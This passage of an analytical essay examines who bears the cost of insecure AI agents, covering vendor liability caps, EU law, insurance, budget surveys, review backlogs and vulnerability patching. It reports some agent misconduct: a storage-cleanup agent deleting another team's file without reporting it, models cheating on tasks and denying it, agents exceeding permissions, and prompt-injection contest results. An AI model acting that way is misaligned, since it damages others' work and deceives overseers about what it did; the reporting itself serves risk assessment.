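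This fits the evidence on AI mandates fairly well. A company that rewards staff for using AI but gives them no more time to review the results is in effect telling them to skip checks. But the argument depends on checking remaining expensive. Much of OpenAI's new monitoring is automated and costs roughly 20% as much as the computing it covers, which would often be less than paying a person. Catalini and colleagues reply that using AI to check AI gives false confidence, because the two may share blind spots. That is plausible when one model checks another's reasoning, but less of a worry when ordinary software enforces a rule, such as a limit on how many records an assistant can open in an hour.

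*Some Simple Economics of AGI* is a theory of how AI could change the whole economy, and it doesn't estimate how many firms skip checks today. It advises policymakers to make firms liable for the risks they create, so that careful firms don't lose out to reckless ones. If that worked, the firm in the example would owe its customers $4 per unchecked task, so the $3 check would save it money.

### What vendors' contracts cover

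Contracts settle much of who pays for a breach before it happens. Business software contracts usually limit what the supplier owes if something goes wrong, often to the fees the customer paid over the previous twelve months. The standard business terms of OpenAI and Anthropic have followed this pattern, with exceptions for some claims. Large customers can sometimes negotiate a higher limit for data breaches.

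Suppose a firm pays a vendor $200,000 a year for AI agents, and a breach costs the firm $3 million and its customers $7 million. If the contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees, the vendor owes at most $200,000, or 2% of the total, even if the breach was largely its fault. The customers have no contract with the vendor, so they would have to claim against the firm, whose own terms may limit what it owes them.

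This supports Tsoy's assumption that the deploying firm bears the direct cost. It also means a vendor's incentive to prevent such a breach comes mostly from the business it might lose afterwards, which may not be much if its customers would find it expensive to switch.

There are reasonable arguments for the caps. The vendor doesn't decide whether an assistant can open one customer's record or fifty thousand, and a firm that could pass all its losses to its vendor would have less reason to restrict access. A single flaw in a popular model could also harm thousands of firms at once, and unlimited liability might bankrupt even a large vendor. These are good reasons to make the deploying firm pay for damage caused by careless permissions. They are weaker when the vendor caused the problem, for example by failing to protect credentials it stored. A cap based on fees protects the vendor equally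 in both cases, so it doesn't reward the vendor for doing its share of the security work.

### The EU's new product liability rules

Contracts can't remove every claim. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software, including AI systems, as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove a defect, the harm and the link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If a case is technically very complex, a court can presume the defect or the link.

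Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, courts must take cybersecurity requirements into account when deciding whether a product is defective. A manufacturer can be liable for failing to supply a security update that was within its control. It can't reduce its liability by pointing out that a hacker exploited the defect, or by writing an exclusion into its contract with the injured person. These rules would give a vendor of agents a reason to keep fixing a model's weaknesses after the sale.

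But the directive covers only certain kinds of harm to individuals: death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that they don't use professionally. Businesses can't claim under it, and individuals can't claim for purely financial losses or breaches of privacy alone. The directive would help someone whose personal files an agent deleted, or who was injured by an agent controlling a physical device, but it changes little for the most likely harms from office agents. If the account managers' assistant leaked the customer database, for example, nobody would be injured and the data would still be intact.

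European data protection law fills part of the gap. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, people can claim compensation for the misuse of their personal data, and regulators can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover for the most serious violations. These claims and fines fall mostly on the firm that decides how to use the data, which is usually the firm deploying the agent. The European Commission has withdrawn a separate proposal that would have made it easier to sue over harm caused by AI. So even in Europe, the law gives deploying firms more reason than vendors to take customers' losses into account.

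### Insurance

Insurance can strengthen a firm's incentive to invest in security if the insurer inspects the firm's access controls and charges less for good ones, since the firm is then rewarded immediately. But if the insurer charges every firm the same premium, insurance removes much of the firm's incentive to invest in security.

Some insurers have responded to AI by excluding it from coverage. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard policy wording many American insurers use, introduced optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley had already drafted a much broader exclusion for several kinds of professional and management liability. After a data breach, a firm would normally claim on a cyber policy, which is a different type of cover, and exclusions vary between policies. A firm could still find that a policy it relied on doesn't cover what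 its agent did.

Insurers may exclude AI losses only because they have too little data to set a price, so exclusions don't prove that AI is too dangerous. Exclusions also give firms more reason to restrict their agents, because a firm that can't insure against a breach has to pay for it in full. This incentive doesn't help outsiders who have no legal claim, and it fails when the firm is too small to pay. A start-up with $1 million in the bank and access to other companies' data can't lose more than $1 million, however much damage its agent does.

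Other insurers sell cover designed for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025, Armilla, a start-up working with underwriters at Lloyd's of London, began selling cover for failures of AI tools. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company combines insurance for agents with a security standard and audits. The cyber insurer Coalition extended its policies in 2024 to cover security failures caused by AI.

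Insurance that comes with an audit is the most promising kind for security, because an auditor can ask what an agent can access and the insurer can charge accordingly. Catalini and colleagues expect businesses that offer this to become very valuable as checking becomes scarcer. But even a well-designed policy prices only the losses that the firm would otherwise pay. In the example with the $3 check, an insurer would charge for the $1 that mistakes cost the firm and ignore the $4 they cost customers, unless the law let customers claim it.

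### Whether buyers can tell vendors apart

A vendor protected by a liability cap could still invest in security to win customers or charge them more. In Tsoy's model, the vendor has no competitors and invests only because it can charge higher fees for a safer product. A vendor gets neither benefit unless buyers can tell a safer agent from a riskier one.

Until recently, buyers had little independent safety data on AI models. Most of the public data come from the developers' own tests, as InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) notes. On 1 December 2026, Gray Swan, an AI safety and security start-up, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own tests, partly to help businesses judge the risk of deploying a particular model. The tracker has reports on 78 models and covers 17 kinds of test.

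The results that attracted the most attention concern cheating, where an agent takes a shortcut that makes a task look properly done when it isn't. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test with 25 scenarios in 11 environments, in which Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion.

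| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

With only 25 scenarios, the difference between 0.8% and 1.1% probably means little, but 62.8% is too far from either to ignore. OpenAI has the best score, although it also had the worst security incident of the year. Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so a buyer has to compare individual models rather than rely on the vendor's name.

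Cheating matters for security because an agent that ignores limits to finish a task can do damage without any attacker, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did. Cawley (2026) makes that argument in the headline of *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, and InternetUA cites Anthropic research from August in which models that learned to cheat in training later misbehaved more seriously. But a model that never cheats may still follow instructions in a hostile email, so for the account managers' assistant, a buyer would learn more from Gray Swan's separate test of prompt injection.

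Gray Swan also pays members of the public to attack models. In a contest from 16 to 27 November, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8% succeeded. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. That difference is large enough to help a buyer choose a model. But even at a 0.3% success rate, a persistent attacker would eventually succeed, so the buyer would still need to limit what the model can access.

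Rankings also depend on the test. In July the UK AI Security Institute tested five leading models for cheating on hacking tasks. All five cheated, and most didn't admit it when asked (Ana Maria Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). These results don't conflict with Gray Swan's, because Gray Swan's scenarios are ordinary tasks and most of the models in the table are newer. But a firm that wants an agent for security work shouldn't assume that a low score on Gray Swan's test will carry over. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train on them, which also makes it hard for buyers to check whether the tests resemble their own work.

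The tracker gives vendors a reason to compete on how their models behave, a pressure the single vendor in Tsoy's model doesn't face. It doesn't measure how well a vendor protects stored credentials, separates customers' data or responds to alerts. Even excellent scores for OpenAI's models in June would not have shown a buyer whether anyone was monitoring the tests that led to the break-in. The deploying firm's customers know even less. They usually can't find out which agents can open their records, so they can't switch to a more careful firm.

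## What budget figures and surveys show

Customers and other outsiders usually can't see what a firm spends on security. US rules require listed companies to describe how they manage cyber risk, but not to state how much they spend on it. Most published figures therefore come from surveys, and most of the organisations behind them sell security products or advice, or invest in companies that do.

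The surveys can still test two claims. Chris Schueler of Cyderes said that "not one" CISO he asked had received extra money to secure AI, while defenders say that spending is catching up.

### How fast budgets are growing

The most useful budget survey comes from IANS, a research and advisory firm, and Artico Search, a recruiter of security executives. Their latest results, published on 15 September 2026, are based on a sample of 500 US security executives (Muncaster, 2026, *AI the Top Priority for New Spend as Cyber Budgets Flatline*). Security budgets grew by an average of 5% in 2026, up from 4% in 2025. The 2025 rate was the lowest in five years, down from 8% in 2024 (Hildreth, 2025, *IANS Research and Artico Search Release Security Budget Benchmark Report*).

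Average budget growth in 2026 was higher than most firms saw. Hinton (2026) reports in *AI Security Spending Takes Priority. Most Budgets Stay Flat Or Shrink* that median growth was zero, with 45% of budgets flat and another 10% falling. Companies backed by venture capital raised their budgets by 14% on average, while government bodies and non-profits raised theirs by 1%.

IANS also asked about funding for AI, and the answers depended on where the money came from:

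| How the organisation pays for AI | Share of organisations | Share of these reporting more AI funding |
|---|---|---|
| A separate line or subcategory in the security budget | 24% | 70% |
| Within the general security budget | 38% | 42% |
| Through IT, data or innovation budgets | 38% | 31% |

Combining the rows gives about 45% of organisations with more AI funding. That is far more than Schueler's "not one", but still less than half, even though many firms were giving agents more authority that year. It fits better with Gary Brickhouse's milder account, in which security teams were managing with what they had and expected more funding in 2027. As Hinton points out, the figures don't show whether having a separate budget line leads to more funding or whether firms create one once the sums get large.

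Two other surveys point to faster growth. In March, the consulting firm BCG and GLG, a company that connects clients with paid experts, surveyed 302 security leaders. BCG's *Cybersecurity Budgets Are Growing Fast. AI Threats Are Growing Faster* (2026) puts budget growth in 2025 at 12%, three times the IANS figure for that year. Exabeam, which sells software for security teams, surveyed 750 IT decision-makers. Tarre's *AI drives cyber budgets yet remains first on the chop list* (2026) reports that 95% of them planned to raise security budgets in 2026 and 74% expected double-digit growth. ISG's *2026 Cybersecurity Study* (2026), with 201 respondents, matches the IANS figure of 5%.

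In October the venture capital firm a16z published a survey of 100 CISOs at companies with more than 1,000 employees. *The New Security Agenda* (Zhang and Colby, 2026) reports that 87% expected security spending to rise, mainly because of attackers' use of AI and their own companies' AI deployments. Venture capital firms profit when start-ups they fund sell more security software, so a16z has a financial interest in that forecast.

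Some of the disagreement comes from comparing plans with results. In the IANS survey, 64% of CISOs expected an increase in 2027, but only 45% got one in 2026. The difference between plans and results doesn't explain why BCG found 12% and IANS found 4%, since both figures describe 2025. The two surveys probably reached different kinds of firms. IANS covered only the United States, while BCG covered several regions. Neither used a random sample, so there is no good way to choose between them.

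Help Net Security's *CISOs grapple with AI demands within flat budgets* reports figures from RH-ISAC, through which retail and hospitality companies share information about threats. A sector body like this has less reason to exaggerate than a security vendor. Its members' security spending rose from 0.57% of revenue to 0.75% in 2025. This increase of almost a third would strongly support the companies' defenders if the same companies answered in both years. Otherwise, much of it may reflect a change in who replied.

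The reasons CISOs gave for budget changes fit poorly with the defenders' claim that companies pay once they can see a danger. Among CISOs whose budgets grew, 48% cited greater business or operational risk, but only 3% cited a major breach in their industry. Among those whose budgets shrank, 78% blamed company-wide cost-cutting, a reason unrelated to the level of risk.

### AI for security and security for AI

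A larger security budget doesn't necessarily protect a firm's agents, even if the new money goes to "AI security". That phrase can refer to AI tools for the security team, such as software that sorts alerts, as well as to protections for AI systems, such as limits on what the account managers' AI assistant can open.

The most widely reported IANS finding is mostly about using AI for security rather than securing AI. Jones (2026), in *AI is now leading driver of new cybersecurity spending*, says about seven in ten CISOs made AI their top priority for new spending. But Lagonsin (2026), in *AI tops cybersecurity spending as CISOs boost budgets*, calls the category "AI for security". Jones names two uses for the money: automating security operations and improving identity and access management, which controls who can log in to what. Better access management could help restrict agents, but it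 also covers every human employee.

In Muncaster's figures, 69% of respondents chose AI as a priority, 51% chose automation of security operations and 39% chose identity management. These add up to 159% because, as Hinton notes, respondents could choose several priorities. The 69% is therefore not the share who put AI first.

Some surveys do separate the two purposes. When Exabeam asked what was driving budget growth, 44% named AI and automation and 32% named their company's adoption of AI, according to Fast Company Middle East's *95% of companies are boosting cyber budgets*. The research firm ETR (2026) surveyed 517 security leaders and found that protecting language models and generative AI had overtaken cloud security as their top budget priority. In the a16z survey, by contrast, automating the security team's work got the most first-place votes, although some CISOs ranked securing their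 own AI first.

| Survey question | Answer | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| IANS: priorities for new money | 69% chose AI | Mostly tools for the security team |
| IANS: AI's share of the security budget | 3% | AI security tools, with no split by purpose |
| a16z: will security spending rise? | 87% expect it to | The whole security budget |
| ISG: is the budget enough for AI-related risks? | 58% said no | Possibly both attackers' AI and the firm's own |
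| Exabeam: is the firm's own AI adoption driving growth? | 32% said yes | Closer to protecting the firm's own AI |
| ETR: top budget priority | Protecting language models and generative AI | The firm's own AI |

In the IANS survey, software's share of security budgets rose from 29% to 35% in a year, and the AI category, at 3%, accounts for half of that rise. But IANS had not listed AI separately before, so some of the 3% may be money that firms were already spending under another category.

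### What 6% of a security budget buys

In February 2026, Arkose Labs, which sells protection against fraud, bots and hostile AI agents, surveyed 300 leaders in security, fraud, identity and AI, mostly at large organisations. On average, they said that about 6% of their security budgets went to AI-agent risk (Arkose Labs, 2026).

Jones reports that budgets in IANS's data range from about $1 million a year at companies with revenue of $100 million or less to more than $30 million at those with revenue above $10 billion. Six percent of those budgets is about $60,000 at the low end and more than $1.8 million at the high end. If a security engineer costs $200,000 a year, the smaller amount pays for less than a third of one engineer and the larger for at least nine.

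Firms probably do not know the 6% precisely. Only 10% of Arkose Labs' respondents said they did not track agent risk separately, whereas 76% of organisations in the IANS survey had no separate budget line even for AI as a whole. Larger firms may keep better accounts, but it seems more likely that many of Arkose's respondents gave a rough estimate. The 6% also combines two risks, because Arkose's report discusses both hostile agents sent by outsiders and the firm's own agents. A bank could count software that blocks fraudulent bots as agent security spending without changing what its own agents are permitted to do.

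Arkose claims a margin of error of 5.6 percentage points. That is correct for a random sample of 300, but a marketing firm ran this survey and nothing suggests that it picked the respondents at random. The margin also doesn't account for respondents who guessed, or who understood "AI-agent risk" differently.

However, the 6% figure may leave out some useful spending. The cost of narrowing permissions seldom appears in a security budget, and 38% of organisations in the IANS survey paid for AI from budgets outside security.

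Even an exact 6% could not show that a firm spends too little, because the right amount depends on authority exposure. Take a firm with a security budget of $10 million, of which $600,000 goes to agents. Suppose the chance of a breach through an agent follows the curve used earlier for Gordon and Loeb's model, 0.5/(1 + z), where z is spending on agent security in millions of dollars. If a breach would cost the firm L million, the best amount to spend is √(L/2) − 1 million, or nothing if that is negative:

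| Loss from a breach | Best spending on agents | What $600,000 amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | $0 | All waste |
| $5.1 million | $0.6 million | The right amount |
| $10 million | $1.24 million | About half of the right amount |
| $20 million | $2.16 million | Just over a quarter of the right amount |

Both firms would report 6%, even if the $2 million firm used agents only to summarise public documents and the $20 million firm let them change live systems.

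Comparing security spending with AI spending doesn't solve the problem, because token use is a poor guide to risk. An agent that drafts code all day in an isolated test environment uses many tokens but can do little damage, while one that sends a single payment uses very few and can do more. The Bain consultant's hypothetical company with 20,000 developers spends $48 million a year on tokens. If it had a security budget of $30 million and spent 6% of that on agents, the $1.8 million would be less than 4% of its token bill, but that low ratio wouldn't show that it was spending too little.

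A few surveys include questions about exposure. In January 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, surveyed 228 IT and security professionals. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* reports that only 15% said their organisations had no agents in production, while 41% had agents working on infrastructure and IT operations. This suggests that exposure is high at many firms. A useful test would compare each firm's spending with what its own agents can reach, but none of the published results do.

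### Which controls firms have in use

Surveys of controls avoid some of these problems, since a respondent is more likely to know whether the firm logs its agents' actions than what share of the budget goes to agent risk. BCG asked which measures organisations were using to secure AI systems, agents and the accounts that software uses:

| Control | In use |
|---|---|
| Formal AI governance processes | 41% |
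| Managing and regularly replacing passwords and access tokens | 31% |
| Monitoring and logging of agents | 23% |
| Guardrails on agents' actions | 17% |
| Detection of prompt injection | 16% |

BCG's article on the survey does not mention that only 70 of the 302 respondents answered this question. The 23% is therefore about 16 organisations. Even if the 70 were a random sample, the true figure could be anywhere from about 13% to 33%. But a third would still be low for a basic control, so the small sample does not change the conclusion unless the 70 were unusually careless.

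BCG's slides also support the defenders. Another 37% of those respondents were piloting agent monitoring, and 34% were piloting guardrails. If most pilots lead to full use, a majority would soon be monitoring their agents. But some pilots never lead to full use, and firms were already using agents while they piloted these controls. This fits the complaint that firms spend too late better than the one that they refuse to spend.

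The Cloud Security Alliance's 228 respondents gave similar answers. According to *Security Point Break* (2026), 22% said they applied access controls very consistently to agents, and a third did not know how often their organisations replaced agents' credentials. Okta, which sells identity software, surveyed 306 security executives for *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026). Only 47% were confident they could identify all the agents in their organisations, and 46% were confident they could centrally control what those agents could access.

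Even these modest levels of confidence may be too high. In a separate survey by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), 68% of respondents reported strong visibility of their agents, yet 82% had found previously unknown agents in the past year. At least half must therefore be in both groups. Some may have found these agents because their visibility was good, but many were probably overconfident.

It is harder to show that the controls work. BCG says organisations with more controls were far less likely to report serious harm from AI threats, but it compared 18 organisations with 26, so one organisation changes the smaller group's result by nearly six percentage points. IANS found a similar pattern among 113 CISOs. Those with mature AI security programmes rated their current AI risk at 3.7 out of 10, compared with 7.8 for those with immature programmes (Lagonsin, 2026, *CISOs say AI risk falls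 with stronger security programmes*). But each CISO rated both the programme and the risk, and a CISO who thinks highly of the programme will tend to rate the risk as low.

Scans of companies' systems can be better evidence than opinions, because a scan can find an unpatched program that the CISO has forgotten. Woo (2026), in *2026 State of AI Security*, uses data that the security company Orca collected from more than 1,200 organisations' cloud systems between April and June, and concludes that adoption has outpaced security on almost every measure. However, Orca sells the scanning product, and its customers aren't a random sample.

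### How often firms report incidents with agents

Incident rates vary so much between surveys that none of them can serve as an estimate for firms in general.

| Survey | Sponsor's business | Who answered | Firms with an agent incident in the past year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance for Zenity, September and November 2025 | Security and governance for AI agents | 445 IT and security professionals | 47% |
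| Cloud Security Alliance for Token Security, January 2026 | Finding agents and controlling their access | 418 IT and security professionals | 65% |
| Gravitee, December 2025 | Software for managing agents | 750 chief technology officers and technology vice presidents | 88%, including suspected incidents |

The first two surveys are the most useful to compare because the same non-profit ran both. The periods they covered overlap by eight to ten months, so a real rise from 47% to 65% is unlikely. The sponsors each helped write the questions, and the difference probably comes from the wording and from who chose to answer.

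Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) reports as its main finding that 53% of organisations have had agents exceed their intended permissions. In the same release, Zenity's chief executive says such violations are routine for nine in ten organisations. The only figure close to that is the 8% who said their agents never exceed their permissions. But the other 92% include organisations where violations are rare or where nobody knows whether they happen, and those answers don't show that violations are routine.

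In the Token Security survey, 61% of organisations that had incidents reported exposed data and 35% reported financial losses. The Paypers makes clear that these percentages apply only to organisations that had incidents. As shares of all respondents, they are about 40% and 23%. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, nobody reported an incident without material business impact. That is strange, because with most kinds of security incident, many cases do no material harm. Perhaps respondents counted only the serious ones, or the questionnaire made it hard to answer "no impact".

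Gravitee's (2026) 88% figure comes from asking about incidents that firms had "experienced or suspected", and a suspicion can be anything from evidence of stolen data to a log entry that nobody followed up. Gravitee's examples of agents going wrong also include acting on outdated information, which is often just a mistake. Gravitee says that 47% of 3 million agents are unmonitored, which is 1.41 million, but it gives the number first as an estimated 1.5 million and then as more than 1.5 million.

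The UK government's Cyber Security Breaches Survey uses a random sample and is not run by a vendor. In its 2025 edition, 74% of large businesses reported a cyber breach or attack of any kind in the previous year, and phishing emails were by far the most common. It would be surprising if more firms had trouble with their own agents than received a phishing email. The definitions differ, since an agent that deletes the wrong file has not suffered an attack, but Gravitee's figure still looks much too high as a measure of security breaches.

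Arkose's most quoted figure, that 97% of leaders expect a material incident involving AI agents within a year, measures expectations rather than incidents. Its definition of "material" includes operational disruption and customer impact, and covers attacks by outsiders' agents. A large bank that answered yes may simply have expected a fraudster to use an agent against it, which is weak evidence of how well the bank secures its own agents. BCG's finding that 89% of organisations experienced AI-enabled attacks has the same limitation.

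None of these surveys gives the share of breaches that involve agents, because they count firms rather than breaches. A firm with one agent incident and 200 other incidents counts the same as a firm whose only incident involved an agent. IBM's 2025 report on the cost of data breaches comes closer to measuring that share. Of the 600 organisations it studied, all of which had suffered a breach between March 2024 and February 2025, 13% reported a breach of an AI model or application. Of those, 97% said they lacked proper access controls for AI.

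IBM, which sells security services, includes chatbots and other AI software in its category, so agents' share at that time was probably well below 13%. Firms have given agents far more authority since then, and the share may have risen a lot. The 97% figure also has no comparison group. If nearly all firms whose AI wasn't breached also lacked those controls, the figure would not show that the missing controls caused the breaches.

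### How far the figures support each side

The surveys moderately support critics who say employers deploy agents before they can control them. BCG, Okta and the Cloud Security Alliance surveyed different groups with different questions, and each found that many firms run agents they can't fully track or restrict. The sponsors' interests make the exact percentages doubtful, but the admissions are more credible because a security executive gains little personally from saying that the firm can't list its own agents.

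The spending figures support neither side well. Budgets are growing on average, as the defenders say, but the typical budget in the IANS survey did not grow, and much of the new money for AI seems to go to tools for the security team. The critics can't conclude that 6% is too little without knowing what the agents at those firms can access.

The surveys also provide almost no information about vendors, because the respondents work mainly at firms that buy or deploy AI. Even if they all answered fully and honestly, their answers would not show whether OpenAI or Google spends enough on security.

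A better survey of deploying firms could ask each CISO about specific requests instead of budget shares: which controls for agents they had requested in the past year, what each would have cost, what the agents could access without that control, and who turned down any that were refused. Several refusals of cheap controls on powerful agents would be stronger evidence of under-investment than any percentage published so far.

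## Whether security review keeps pace with delivery

If an agent lacks a control it needs, the firm usually finds out during security review, and someone then has to choose between adding the control and keeping the launch date. Critics say AI has made review harder because staff now write code and build agents faster than reviewers can check them. Defenders reply that reviewers have AI tools too.

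### How a review works

Practice varies between companies, but a full review of the account managers' assistant would go through six steps:

| Step | What reviewers ask | Who can usually block the release | How teams cut it short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model (a list of what could go wrong) | Could a hostile email make the assistant send out customer records? | A security engineer, if a manager agrees | They copy the last project's list, or write it after building the product |
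| Permissions check | Does it need the whole database, or one record at a time? | The owners of the mailbox, database and repository | They grant broad access "for now" |
| Code review | Does the connecting code enforce those limits? | A second engineer | A colleague glances at a large change and approves it |
| Testing | What does it do with a hostile email or the wrong customer's name? | The testing or security team | They test only normal use |
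| Sign-off | Is the remaining risk acceptable? | The business owner, and sometimes the CISO | They launch with a promise to fix problems later |
| Re-check | Have new tools, data or a new model changed the answers? | The system owners, who can withdraw access | Nobody schedules it |

Some of these vetoes are much stronger than others. A code repository can block any change that a second engineer hasn't approved, so a team in a hurry would have to change its settings to get around the rule. A threat model is only a document, and a launch can go ahead while people are still arguing about it. Deadlines affect the last steps before release most, because by then the team has used up its spare time and somebody has promised a release date.

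Repeating security reviews matters more for agents than for most software, because an agent can change without anyone at the firm writing code. The vendor can replace the underlying model, or an account manager can connect the agent to a new tool. Code reviewers would then have nothing to review, even if the change made the agent more dangerous.

### The arithmetic of a backlog

Suppose a team can review 40 changes a week and receives 35. It keeps up, with a little slack for holidays and difficult cases. If AI tools double submissions to 70, the queue grows by 30 a week. After ten weeks it holds 300 changes, and a new one waits seven and a half weeks for review.

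The firm could hire more reviewers. If each handles four changes a week, it would need 18 instead of ten to stop the queue from growing. The extra eight would cost $1.6 million a year at $200,000 per engineer. Clearing the 300 waiting changes over the next ten weeks would take 25 reviewers, and the queue would keep growing while the firm looked for them.

The team could instead rank changes by risk. If 14 of the 70 affect credentials, customer data or an agent's permissions, and the team spends twice the usual time on each, they take up 28 of its 40 weekly slots. That leaves 12 for the other 56, so about one in five of those gets a review. This costs almost nothing, but it relies on someone sorting the changes correctly, which is hard when a permission looks as minor as the one Meta's forum agent had.

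Automated review does even better in theory. Suppose five of the 70 changes contain a serious flaw, and a tool catches four of them but also wrongly flags 13 of the 65 sound ones. People check those 17 changes and have time for 23 of the other 53, so they have a 43% chance of checking the flawed change that the tool missed. But if the tool wrongly flagged 39 of the sound changes, people would have 43 to check each week, more than the 40 they have time for, and the queue would grow again.

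Finally, the firm could release the extra 30 changes a week without review. If flaws are spread evenly, about two serious ones would go out each week. That may be acceptable for changes that are easy to reverse and can't reach anything valuable, but it is reckless for the rest.

Reviewers under pressure may also work faster. To get through 70 changes in the time they used to spend on 40, they would have to cut the average time per review by 43%. The queue would disappear and every change would still have an approval, so a manager who tracked only waiting times would think the problem had been solved.

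A doubling is not an extreme assumption. Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, analysed data from more than 10,000 developers for *The AI Productivity Paradox* (2025). Developers on teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more code changes, and review times rose by 91%. These are correlations, and the review times cover all code review, not just security review. Coding agents have also become much more capable since the report.

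### Flaws in AI-written code

More code might not mean more flaws if AI writes safer code than people do. But if the number of code changes doubled, the average number of flaws per change would have to halve to keep the total from rising.

The studies don't suggest that security review had kept pace with delivery by 2025, though few of them compare AI with people directly. *Specification-Driven Development as the Foundation of AI-Native Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026) cites a controlled experiment in which participants with an AI assistant wrote significantly less secure code than those without one, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. The experiment's design suits the question, but the assistant it used is now several generations old.

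In *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, Schreiber and Tippe (2025) collected 7,703 GitHub files whose authors had credited an AI tool and found no identifiable flaw in 87.9% of them. That is more reassuring than most results, but 39% of the files were documentation. If the documentation contained no code that could be flawed, about 20% of the other files had flaws, compared with 12% of the full sample. More than 90% of the files came from ChatGPT, and developers who publicly credit an AI tool may not be typical.

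Laboratory tests tend to give higher figures. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a study in which 45% of samples failed security tests and newer, larger models did no better than older ones. Earlier tests listed in *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (2026) found flaws in from a quarter of JavaScript snippets to at least 62% of code in C, where memory errors are easy to make. Researchers often choose tasks that invite a particular mistake, so these rates are a better measure of how models handle error-prone tasks than of how often everyday code is flawed.

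*Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (Kahn and Hastings, 2026), a small study, may be the most relevant recent research for AI mandates. Kahn and Hastings gave ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini identical requests for the kind of automation script that an office worker without programming experience might ask for. Every script had exploitable flaws. Nine of the 17 types of flaw appeared in all three tools' code, so switching tools would not have helped much. The study did not include human-written scripts for comparison, and Anthropic's Claude Code reviewed the code, so some of the flaws may be overstated. But a script like this often reaches company systems without passing through any of the six steps, because the person who made it doesn't think of it as software.

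Professional developers don't always check AI-written code either. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* reports a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells a code-scanning tool. Ninety-six percent did not fully trust AI code to work correctly, yet only 48% always checked it before committing it (saving it to the project's shared history). A colleague may still review the code later. James Andersen, an analyst quoted in the article, thinks developers under pressure to deliver faster give the AI "a bit too much latitude".

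### Checks before deployment

The best evidence in companies' defence comes from the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026). The share of organisations that said they had a process to assess the security of AI tools before deploying them rose from 37% in the 2025 edition to 64% in the 2026 edition. The 2026 figure includes 40% that reviewed their tools periodically and 24% that did so only once. The survey had 804 respondents in 92 countries, according to AB Magazine, and they included academics and officials as well as company executives.

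A rise of 27 points in a year is large, and it is evidence against the idea that companies simply don't care. But the figure measures only whether a process exists, so a firm that checks one tool in ten can truthfully say yes. The 24% who assess a tool only once would also miss anything that changes after launch. The Forum published the results in January 2026, before many firms gave their agents the authority they have now.

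Other surveys suggest that organisations can have a process without being ready. In the Cisco report described by Help Net Security, most organisations planned to put agents into business functions, but only 29% said they were prepared to secure them. In Gravitee's survey, the rate of full approval before launch was only 14.4%.

### Finding flaws faster than anyone fixes them

Review only helps if someone fixes what it finds. There is much better data here, because researchers publicly catalogue flaws in widely used software. VulnCheck, which sells data on such flaws, counted 100,222 new entries for 2026 by 13 November. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) compares this with 48,150 in all of 2025 and quotes VulnCheck's Josh Bressers, who attributes most of the surge to AI-assisted searching. Most of these flaws were presumably already in the software, so finding them helps anyone who can install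 the fix in time.

Attackers exploit only a small share of vulnerabilities, which has stayed near 1.4% this year. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the share was 2.7% in late 2023. Garrity, who works at VulnCheck, argued in July that exploitation was not growing nearly as fast as discovery.

If exploited flaws are a steady share of a fast-growing total, their number is growing fast too. VulnCheck recorded 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, or about 83 a month. By mid-November, its total for the year was 1,363. If it counted both figures the same way, attackers began exploiting roughly 190 flaws a month after June, more than double the earlier rate. Garrity's July conclusion may no longer hold.

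Attackers are also getting faster. VulnCheck found that the median time from a flaw's publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. The security company Rapid7 found much faster exploitation in the third quarter, with 71% starting within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026). The two companies probably track different flaws and start counting from different points.

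Firms were fixing security flaws more slowly even before this year's surge. According to CyberScoop, Verizon's 2026 breach report studied how more than 13,000 organisations dealt with flaws that attackers were known to be using. In 2025 the organisations fully fixed 26% of these flaws, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. Meanwhile, the number of such flaws facing the median organisation rose by about half, from 11, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation*.

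Very roughly, then, a typical firm went from fixing four flaws out of 11 to fixing four out of 16. It did about as much work as before while its queue grew, like the review team in the example. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) describes defenders who are working harder than ever and still falling behind. Abbasi's employer, Qualys, supplied more than a billion repair records for Verizon's report and sells tools for fixing flaws.

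### Anthropic's ledger

Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026, gives companies and open-source projects access to its Mythos model to search for flaws. Anthropic also scans open-source software itself and publishes a running count of what it has reported to maintainers, the people who look after each project. Openwall (2026) preserved the figures for May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November:

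| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
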